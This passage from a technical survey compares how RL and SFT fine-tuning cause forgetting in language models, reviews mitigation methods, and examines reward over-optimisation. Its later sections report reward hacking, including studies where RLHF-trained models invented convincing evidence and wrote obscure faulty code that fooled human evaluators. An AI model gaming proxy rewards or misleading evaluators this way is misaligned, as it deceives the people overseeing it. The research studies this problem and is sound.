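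In an earlier version of their paper, Lai and colleagues calculate that the expected risk an RL update poses to old tasks is roughly the risk of an SFT update multiplied by the variance of the reward. For a 0-or-1 reward, that variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. It peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and drops to zero when it always fails, so RL changes the model little on questions that are too hard for it, while SFT still pushes it towards the supplied answer.

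GRPO, as Lai and colleagues define it, divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. The calculation leaves out this step, which cancels the variance factor on any question with mixed results. The formula also compares single updates, and RL may need many more updates to learn the same task. Part of the explanation still holds, because questions on which every attempt fails produce no useful signal. The June 2026 version of the paper relies on this part. After analysing training on questions of varying difficulty, Lai and colleagues conclude that RL concentrates its updates on questions the model can answer meaningfully, and that questions beyond its ability contribute little harmful change.

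### Replications and counterexamples

Chen and colleagues replicated the main finding on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles and tested it on the tasks it had not trained on, as well as on MATH and two safety tests. RL improved the target skill with no noticeable drop elsewhere, while both forms of SFT caused more forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

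One of their results fits the KL explanation badly. In a condition called Self-SFT, the model was trained on its own correct answers, sampled before training began. By the argument above, those answers come from the nearest always-correct distribution, so training on them should have had the same effect as training on the oracle data. But the model still forgot much more than it did under RL at a similar gain. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed much of this forgetting. The model may have overfitted to the fixed set of answers, but this is conjecture.

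Lai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, on seven tasks in sequence. With SFT, accuracy ended an average of 10.4 points below each task's best level, compared with 2.3 points with GRPO. SFT also cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.5% to 30.6%. But GRPO learned some tasks less well. Its final accuracy on questions about pathology images was 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for SFT. GRPO may have forgotten less partly because it learned less, an explanation that the Pareto comparison in *RL's Razor* was designed to rule out.

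Removing the KL penalty barely changed the seven-task average, but training became unstable and the team had to restart it several times. The model also got worse at one general skill. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture, its score with step-by-step reasoning fell from 86.6% to 74.2%. With the penalty, the score rose to 88.5% instead.

Luo and colleagues object that the datasets in that experiment were two to seven years older than the model, so it may have been pretrained on similar material. They assembled five tasks from 2025 on which the starting model did poorly, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. Both RL and SFT caused the model to forget earlier tasks as it was trained on later ones. GRPO's KL penalty slowed the learning of new tasks without preventing this forgetting. The result contradicts the claim that RL is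 immune to forgetting, but it is compatible with RL usually causing less forgetting than SFT. The new tasks differ from those in the earlier experiment in more than age, so the model's familiarity with the older material is only one possible explanation for the different results.

SFT's losses vary just as much. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning (2026)* reports that SFT reduced general scores by 33.2 points on average. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning (2026)* trained two models on answers written by Qwen3 32B. Gemma 3 12B forgot across many more tests than Qwen3 14B, whose own answers were presumably closer to Qwen3 32B's. Qwen3 14B even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions outside its training data.

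Evidence for the KL law is mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities (2026)* compared several ways of teaching new facts to a Qwen and a Llama model. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation rested on only six models, too few to be conclusive. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting (2026)* describes an RL model that retained earlier tasks better than its SFT counterpart despite a larger KL divergence. Divergence on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign, but measuring it doesn't replace testing the old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a shift on one task would disrupt another.

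### Sparse updates and small steps

Another possible explanation is that RL changes fewer weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that RL's updates are sparse, leaving most weights unchanged, while SFT's are dense. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their own runs to bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing few digits. Just above 1, for example, bfloat16 can only represent values about 0.008 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller update. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical. Sparse updates therefore can't explain why old skills were preserved in their experiments.

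The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in response to a given error, matters more. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) argue in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that earlier studies set it too high. They trained models on medical calculations and on matching shoppers' searches to products. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the models kept much more of their ability to follow instructions, do mathematics and write code than they did at higher rates. Performance on the new task was usually comparable, though it was sometimes worse at the lower rate.

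Lin and colleagues' theory explains why small steps help and why some damage remains. For an improvement Δ on the new data and a step size λ, the loss on general text is at most k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ, for constants k₁ and k₂. Shrinking λ toward zero removes the second term but leaves the first. The constants depend mainly on tokens to which the starting model gave low probability, because these produce the largest updates. A model's own samples contain few such tokens, which may be another reason RL does little damage, although they did not test RL.

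They name *RL's Razor* among the studies whose SFT results may reflect overly aggressive training. In its language experiments, the SFT learning rates ran from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, at least ten times the rate that Lin and colleagues recommend. RL used 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, so higher rates alone don't explain why SFT did worse, but a wider search might have found better SFT models. The criticism applies more strongly to Lai and colleagues, who gave SFT a learning rate ten times RL's. Chen and colleagues lowered their SFT rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. This reduced forgetting, but the model no longer reached the target score, even with more passes through the data. The size of RL's advantage over carefully tuned SFT remains uncertain.

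### Why early RLHF forgot

These findings seem to conflict with InstructGPT, which got worse at reading comprehension and translation after PPO. The difference is partly due to the baseline. Shenfeld, Chen and Lai and their colleagues all started from models that developers had already turned into assistants, so any skill lost in that process was gone before they began measuring. InstructGPT was compared with a base model, so some of its losses may have come from SFT.

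The results also depend on which skills were tested. InstructGPT lost most on translation and on finding a short answer in a passage, and none of the six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* tests either skill. On HellaSwag, which both papers used, InstructGPT's losses were small. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with smaller losses on multiple-choice questions, and whether modern RL would preserve translation ability is an open question.

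The type of reward may also matter, though the case for this is theoretical. In all three modern comparisons, a program could check the answers. If half of a model's answers are already correct, it can learn to always answer correctly with a divergence of only 0.69. A reward model gives almost every answer a different score, so without a penalty the optimum is the single highest-scoring answer. If that answer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the divergence is 9.2. InstructGPT's KL penalty kept it from that extreme, but the reward kept pushing the policy to change for as long as it could find higher-scoring answers. None of these studies tested this directly by training the same model with both kinds of reward.

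Some evidence suggests that longer training may add to the loss. Reading scores declined during the longer run of the small InstructGPT model, whereas *RL's Razor* used a single pass through the data. But the loss does not always grow with training. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, the RL model's retention dipped at first and then recovered.

The limit that Luo and colleagues derive also fits what happened with InstructGPT, where a larger KL penalty failed and the penalty covered only customers' prompts. Early RLHF didn't always do damage, and the larger models that Bai and colleagues trained mostly kept or improved their scores.

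### Whether the skill is erased

A lower score could mean that training has overwritten a skill, or that the usual prompt no longer triggers it. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) argued for the second explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They proposed that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt requires, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. A prompt that resembles those data then produces the new behaviour even when the user wanted the old one.

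To test this, they rewrote prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same skill. Most fine-tuning data are in English, so translating the prompt into another language was often enough. This restored some of the ability models had lost in instruction training to pick up a pattern from examples. It also led ChatGPT to produce some of the harmful content that safety training had suppressed.

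Recovering a skill proves that it was still in the weights, but failing to recover it is much weaker evidence that it is gone, because a different prompt might have worked. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks (2023)* avoids some of the confusion by defining a capability over a specified set of inputs, so a model can keep a skill on one set and lose it on another.

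A mismatch in answer format can lower a benchmark score without any real loss, so Shenfeld and colleagues instead compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means the texts kept the same arrangement relative to one another, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. SFT had evidently changed more than the format of the model's answers. But a model's representations can change and still contain the information it needs, so the comparison doesn't show which skills, if any, SFT had erased.

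## Training methods that limit forgetting

An ordinary training objective measures only the skills that its prompts exercise, so developers have to protect any other skills they want to keep separately. They can do this by acting on the model's outputs, weights, gradients (the directions in which each training step moves the weights) or training data.

| Method | Acts on | What goes in | What it computes | Extra cost |
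|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | outputs | the reference model | divergence from the reference on the training prompts | a reference pass over every answer |
| Distillation | outputs | a teacher model and prompts | the gap between the teacher's token probabilities and the model's | a teacher pass over every answer |
| Weight penalty | weights | the starting weights | the distance from them | a stored copy of the weights |
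| Low-rank adapters | weights | the frozen starting model | a small set of added weights | none, and training needs less memory |
| Averaging | weights | the models before and after training | a weighted mean of the two | tests of several mixes |
| Gradient projection | gradients | a few hundred examples of the skills to protect | the part of each update that does not conflict with them | extra gradient calculations |
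| Replay | data | old training data | ordinary text prediction on it | many more training tokens |
| Data selection | data | the new data and a sample of general data | a risk score for each example | one scoring pass before training |

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) keep the original weights fixed and train two thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts the kinds of change training can make, but the changes can still be large.

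### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that studied learning rates, compared most of these methods in a single setting in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (EMNLP 2024). They used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose public pretraining data let them test replay. They first trained the model with SFT on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured every loss against that SFT model.

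Most of their runs used rejection sampling fine-tuning instead of PPO. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. A reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Like RL, this method trains the model on its own samples, but it never directly lowers the probability of a bad answer.

As the reward rose, scores fell steadily on French-to-English translation and on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP). Scores on four multiple-choice tests, which the paper groups as common-sense questions, rose at first and then fell. InstructGPT had also become worse at translation and reading comprehension, but here the baseline was the SFT model, so the losses came from the RLHF stage.

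The team then tried early stopping, two weight penalties, LoRA, distillation from the SFT model and a moving average of the weights during training. Each reduced forgetting, and each also lowered the reward. The best Pareto front, ahead of nearly all the others, came from a simple mix of the weights before and after RLHF:

θ_avg = (1 − a) · θ_old + a · θ_new

This gives the SFT model at a = 0 and the RLHF model at a = 1. At a = 0.4, a weight that RLHF had raised from 0.10 to 0.20 becomes 0.14. A developer can train once and then test any number of mixes, whereas each new penalty strength requires its own training run.

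The comparison may have disadvantaged some of the other methods. To test the penalties, LoRA and distillation, Lin and colleagues trained the SFT model on a fixed set of the best answers from a finished RLHF run. Chen and colleagues later found that a model forgets more when trained on a fixed set of its own answers than on fresh ones, so these methods might do better inside a live RL run.

The team tested the KL penalty separately, with PPO. Raising its coefficient from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a better trade-off. The penalty was still necessary for stability, because with a coefficient below 0.05 the model collapsed before it reached its highest possible reward. Warning signs included sudden refusals and unfinished sentences.

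### Why averaging might help, and in which layers

OpenLLaMA-3B, a transformer, processes text through a stack of 26 layers. Lin and colleagues divided the stack into three blocks and averaged the weights of one block at a time, keeping the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the scores on the old tasks, while averaging the other blocks gave different trade-offs. Averaging the early layers also helped models trained with PPO and DPO.

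The proposed explanation for why averaging models helps is based on features, the pieces of evidence a model uses to produce its output. A classifier might recognise a dog by its shape or by the texture of its coat, and either feature can fail on a particular picture. Two models trained for similar tasks may rely on different features, so their average can draw on both sets, which are less likely to fail together than either is to fail alone.

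In the paper's simplified classifier, averaging two models that each use n features and share m of them multiplies the quantity that determines accuracy by √(2n / (n + m)). With 20 features each and 10 in common, the factor is 1.15. It is 1.41 if they share none and 1, meaning no gain, if they share all 20. Averaging also brings no gain if the two tasks have nothing in common. The researchers argue that early layers hold general features, such as representations of words, that help with both translation and scoring well with a reward model. The proof covers only a one-layer classifier, so applying it to the early layers of a language model is an analogy, although the experiment with the three blocks supports it.

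The researchers used this idea to give each block its own mixing ratio while keeping the mean ratio at a chosen value, a. They chose the ratios that made the mixed model most likely to reproduce about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model. This gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than a single ratio did. Using six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than using three, probably because the extra ratios overfitted to the reward. A rival method that tuned the ratios on reading comprehension hardly helped with common-sense questions, so tuning a mix on one skill may not protect another.

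The method also worked on Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model trained with DPO. Reading scores rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. These small gains came at a = 0.2, the value Lin and colleagues recommend. By the formula, that mix is 80% the older model, so it is surprising that the win rate did not fall. A developer would do better to test several values than to copy this one.

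### Why replay did worse on two of three benchmarks

OpenAI recovered much of the performance InstructGPT lost during RL by mixing pretraining text into the training. Lin and colleagues tested this method, known as replay, with up to four times as many pretraining tokens as alignment tokens. Replay did better than weight averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation.

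The paper suggests that the replayed text was too small a sample to cover everything the model had learned. The alignment data came to 400 million tokens and the pretraining data to 1.2 trillion, and even the largest replay set was only about 0.13% of the pretraining data. (The paper gives lower figures, 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another.) The sample's size can only be part of the explanation, because a random sample keeps each kind of text in roughly its original proportion. But a small sample may contain too little of a rare kind of text, such as French, to preserve the skills that depend on it.

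### Merging at every training step

Averaging after training can only pick a point between two finished models. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, instead merge at every training step:

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + (1 − a) · F(Δ) + a · F(τ)

Δ is the update the optimiser would normally make, and τ is the change that SFT made to the base model's weights. F keeps a random fraction of the entries and sets the rest to zero. Each step therefore follows the preference data and also moves the weights slightly further in the direction that SFT moved them. The method has to hold τ in memory, which amounts to a second set of weights.

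The researchers, at Alibaba's Qwen team, trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs. The table gives each model's average over seven benchmark categories, followed by its AlpacaEval win rate, both in per cent.

| Model | SFT model | Ordinary DPO | DPO, then averaging | DPO with online merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 41.8 / 4.0 | 41.8 / 4.8 | 42.0 / 3.8 | 42.3 / 4.8 |
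| Qwen1.5 7B | 57.3 / 10.7 | 58.4 / 11.7 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 59.5 / 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.7 / 22.9 | 58.0 / 24.1 | 56.8 / 24.1 | 59.3 / 25.7 |

Online merging had the highest benchmark average of the four methods for every model, without losing AlpacaEval wins. Simple averaging did much worse than it had for Lin and colleagues, losing wins on both Qwen models and benchmark points on Llama.

But ordinary DPO had not lowered any of the three averages, so there was no overall tax for online merging to remove. DPO did lower scores in individual categories, such as reading comprehension for the smallest model. About 70% of the gain on Llama came from the category for code-switching, in which a model slips into another language, while the coding score fell by 1.3 points.

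It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from merging. The best value of a was about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so over 1,000 steps merging would add at most 0.05% of the change made by SFT. When a is zero, the method only discards random parts of each update, much like an older technique called ChildTuning. On Llama, ChildTuning gained 1.0 point over ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval, compared with 1.6 for online merging, but only 0.2 on the benchmarks, compared with 1.3.

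Lu and colleagues also tested two other preference-training algorithms on Qwen1.5 7B. Online merging raised the benchmark average from 58.3 to 58.6 with KTO and lowered it from 58.1 to 57.0 with IPO, a variant of DPO. Merging less often reduced scores on MT-Bench, the conversational test, but had less effect on the benchmarks. Merging at every step may therefore improve alignment scores more than it limits forgetting.

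### Removing the conflict from each update

Sun and colleagues leave the finished weights alone and change the gradient. Let g be the update that safety training calls for, and let u be a direction of length 1 in which a small step would change the loss on a skill worth keeping. The method subtracts the part of g that lies along u:

g′ = g − (g · u) u

When there are several protected skills, the method first makes their directions perpendicular to one another, then subtracts the safety gradient's component along each. The result, g′, reduces the safety loss faster than any other update that leaves the protected losses unchanged to a first approximation.

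The two-weight model from the previous section starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 and has to reach w₁ + w₂ = 3 without moving w₁. At the start, the method has nothing to subtract because the old skill has no error and so no gradient. Suppose ordinary training has reached w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 0.1. The old skill's gradient now points along w₁ alone. Subtracting the part of the update in that direction leaves only the change to w₂, and training ends at w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 1.9. Projection keeps the old skill's error at 0.1, compared with 1 under ordinary training, but does not remove the error that was already there.

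The researchers protected two skills, helpfulness and truthfulness, using 200 examples of each. They recalculated the directions every 30 steps during SFT and every 5 during DPO. For comparison, they tried weight averaging, LoRA and replay of 10,000 general examples. These are the results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct after SFT and DPO on safety data.

| Training | StrongREJECT (safety) | IFEval (instructions) | SimpleQA (facts) | MMLU (knowledge) |
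|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| SFT and DPO | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| with averaging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 |
| with LoRA | 100.0 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 64.8 |
| with replay | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| with projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

Projection kept nearly all of the safety gain and instruction-following ability, though it did slightly worse on MMLU than ordinary training. LoRA preserved skills worst, even though it trained far fewer weights. Its learning rate was 100 times higher than that of the other methods, which may have contributed.

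On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, projection recovered 14 of the 24 points lost on IFEval, reaching 57.7%. Averaging did better on IFEval, at 62.1%, but worse on the StrongREJECT safety test, where it scored 83.3% compared with 94.5% for projection. The safety tests covered only requests that a model should refuse, so a model could do well by refusing too readily.

The headline figure exaggerates the benefit of projection. Sun and colleagues report that projection increased Qwen's average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%, but they average the percentage change from the starting model over ten benchmarks, which gives great weight to a test with very low scores. SimpleQA, where the score rose from 0.5% to 3.0%, accounts for about 7.5 percentage points of that increase.

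The method also protects only what its examples represent. In a DPO run on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.9% with only helpfulness examples and 3.2% with only truthfulness examples. When the directions were not recalculated regularly, the score was 1.5%, no better than with ordinary DPO. Plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes and projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, but replay took 4 hours 5 minutes and processed nearly six times as many tokens.

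### Choosing less damaging preference data

Kim and colleagues reduce forgetting by removing risky preference pairs before training begins. They found more forgetting when the starting model already strongly favored either answer in a pair. They combine this sign of risk with two others: the difference in length between the answers and the pair's similarity to general training data.

The length of an answer matters because DPO adds up changes in log-probability over all its tokens. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01, the total rises by 3 for the preferred answer and by 1 for the rejected one. This lowers the DPO loss, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. In a test that sorted pairs by length difference alone, training on the lowest-risk group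 caused 0.38 points of forgetting and training on the third group caused 1.77, but the fourth group caused less than the third, at 1.35.

The method measures similarity by comparing the words in each pair with those in a sample of general data, giving more weight to distinctive words. The researchers argue that pairs with unfamiliar wording produce gradients nearly perpendicular to those of general skills, so selecting them would have an effect similar to projection without changing the optimiser. The measurements only partly support this. Alignment gain fell from 3.80 points in the least similar group to 2.61 in the fourth, but forgetting showed no clear trend. Similarity therefore seems to affect how much a model learns from a pair more than how much it forgets.

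The full method, BALIGN, puts the three risk scores on a common scale, combines them and trains on a chosen share of the lowest-risk pairs. Kim and colleagues report that it gave the best Pareto front in their experiments. It takes little compute because it scores each pair only once. But a filter that avoids strong preferences may also discard the pairs most needed to change the model, such as those in which it favours a harmful answer.

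### Relearning a skill from an earlier version

If a model has already lost a skill, on-policy distillation offers a way to restore it. The developer uses the version from before the loss as the teacher and the current model as the student. The student writes answers to prompts that require the lost skill. For every token in those answers, training compares the student's probability with the teacher's and minimises

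E[ Σ log( π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The sum is over the tokens yₜ of an answer that the student wrote to prompt x. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the sum, and training tends to make the student less likely to choose it.

This is the KL term from the RL objective, without the reward. Unlike with an ordinary KL penalty, the prompts come from the old task, where the developer wants the two models to agree. The method doesn't need reference answers or the original pretraining data. It also gives more detailed feedback than a right-or-wrong reward, because a 200-token answer provides 200 comparisons between the two models. A student that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from it under GRPO but can still learn from the teacher.

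The teacher can't restore a skill that it never had, and training on old prompts can damage the new behaviour, so the developer has to test both afterwards. Chen and colleagues found that fresh samples reduce forgetting, which gives some reason to expect the method to work. Kim and colleagues list self-distillation, including 2026 work by Shenfeld and others, among the remedies for forgetting, but note that research on such remedies has mostly concerned SFT for particular tasks. Lin and colleagues tested distillation with stored answers, so their weaker result is little evidence about the on-policy version.

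RL on the model's own samples can also replace most SFT when a developer adds a skill. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this approach to teach Tibetan to Qwen3 4B in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. They began with SFT on 5,000 examples so that RL would have usable Tibetan answers to reinforce. They then used GRPO, rewarding answers that were close in meaning to a reference text and did not mix languages.

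After training on translation, the model scored 5.15 points higher than an SFT-only model on CMRC, a Chinese reading test. But the SFT-only model was trained for three passes through the data at 40 times the learning rate used for GRPO, which ran for one pass. The learning-rate experiments in the previous section suggest that gentler SFT might have narrowed the gap.

### Use in production models

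The largest models in these comparisons had 8 billion parameters, and most of the results come from SFT, DPO or rejection sampling, so the comparisons offer little evidence about long RLVR runs on large models. Averaging is still easy to try at that scale because it needs only two saved versions of a model and no further training.

InstructGPT, a well-documented production case, used both a KL penalty and replay. Lin and colleagues report that Meta trained its smaller Llama 2-Chat models on the best answers of the 70-billion-parameter version. This is a form of distillation, but it doesn't show that Meta was trying to prevent forgetting. Some published recipes for reasoning models leave out even the KL penalty. Lu and colleagues propose online merging for future RLHF training, but their experiments don't show that Alibaba has used it in a released Qwen model.

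## When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

RL can also make a model worse at what the reward is supposed to measure. Developers want good answers, but a reward model only predicts which answers people would choose, so its score is a proxy for quality. Raising the score improves the answers up to a point, after which quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

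### Why the score is partly a guess

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons by people who often disagree, as InstructGPT's labellers did. When an answer is unlike any that the labellers compared, the reward model extrapolates its score.

The labels can also be wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that better practice could solve from those that would require abandoning RLHF. The first group includes evaluators' carelessness, which companies often reward by paying per example, and their incomplete view of what the model did. In one experiment the paper cites, people watched flat images of a robotic hand learning to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, because from that angle the evaluators couldn't distinguish this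 from grasping. The second group includes tasks that people can't judge well even with full information and plenty of time. In another experiment, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The share of the extra score that reflects real quality is

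Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, only 1 point better than the mean. The score overstates the gain, but a higher score still means a better answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that noise of this kind can't make quality fall.

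They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, it keeps the policy near the region covered by the reward model's training data.

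A weak penalty lets small scoring errors have large effects. In the formula for the optimal policy, overrating an answer by 1 point multiplies its weight by exp(1/β), which grows rapidly as the penalty strength β shrinks. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use this exponential term in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* to derive how much true reward a policy loses by training on the proxy instead of the true reward.

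### The scaling laws

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which Ouyang and colleagues had built for InstructGPT. Gao's team used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

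They optimised in two ways. One was RL with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

RL: R = d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a is how fast true reward rises at first, and b is how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The team proposed the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at 60,000. The RL curve can't be right for very small d, because its slope there is infinite.

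Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5. Under RL, the slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, which is zero when log d = 1, so true reward peaks at about 1.36 when d is about 2.7. It returns to zero when log d = 2, or d is about 7.4, and the policy is then no better than when training began. In terms of KL divergence, which is d², the peak comes at about 7.4 and the return to zero at about 55. The same constants in the best-of-n formula give a peak of 0.5 at d = 1 and zero at d = 2, but these figures don't show which method is better, because the fitted constants differ between the two. In the experiments, best-of-n gained true reward with much less divergence than RL did, though RL eventually reached a higher peak.

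Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the RL peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and delays the decline in quality until d reaches about 4.5. Gao and colleagues found that b fell steadily as they made the reward model larger, while a stayed almost constant under RL. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from RL than one with 1.2 billion, and the true reward for both peaked at almost the same divergence.

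A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, did not improve the true reward at any given divergence. It only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early. The team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

The gold model is also a limitation of the design. Its scores are consistent, whereas people contradict themselves. It also shares an architecture with the proxies, so it may make similar mistakes. Its scores stand in for human judgement, but the design does not test whether people judge correctly, so the curves do not measure the harm done when an answer fools human evaluators.

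### How much data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat each answer's true reward as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

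K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so raising K stops helping once it exceeds the logarithm, and more data doesn't help while K is small. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so doubling the data justifies adding only about 0.7 to the divergence.

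They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they raised M from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable true reward rose roughly in line with √log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. √log M grows by only 40% over that range, even though the amount of data grows 500-fold. The rule still held, but slightly less closely, when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted about as well as √log M. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored answers rather than training a policy with RL, and none of the labels came from people.

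Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward any method could achieve at each level of divergence, then compared real methods with that limit on summarisation and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to the limit throughout, while PPO and GRPO fell well short even after an extensive search for good settings. RL evidently changed these models, which had 1 and 7 billion parameters, more than was necessary to achieve the same reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their exact formula as a correction to the older square-root rule, but the two agree when rewards follow a bell curve, as Aouad and colleagues assume.

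### When the answers fool people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human judgment, which the gold-model experiments left out. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the passage. The researchers ran this task with two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to read it and run their own tests. The reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers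 chose this reward to imitate evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The table shows the change in how often evaluators approved an answer, how often they judged wrongly, and how often they approved a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
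| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first run, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF and spending slightly longer on the programs written after it. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests that the proxy reward caused the problem, rather than RL itself.

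These figures are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that point is well founded. But the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF is unknown, so the 24-point rise in accepted errors can't be treated as typical.

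The experiment still shows why approval is a poor measure of correctness. The approval rate depends on how often the model is right and on how often evaluators accept right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators accept 70% of its correct answers and 41% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 55.5%. If a more persuasive style leads evaluators to accept 65% of the wrong answers, the approval rate rises to 67.5%, even though the model is right no more often. A developer who sees only the approval rate would record a 12-point improvement.

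Approval is still a reasonable measure of tone or readability, which depend on the reader's reaction. For factual questions and code, developers need a sample of answers they already know to be right or wrong, so they can measure how often evaluators accept the wrong ones.

### Rubrics and model judges

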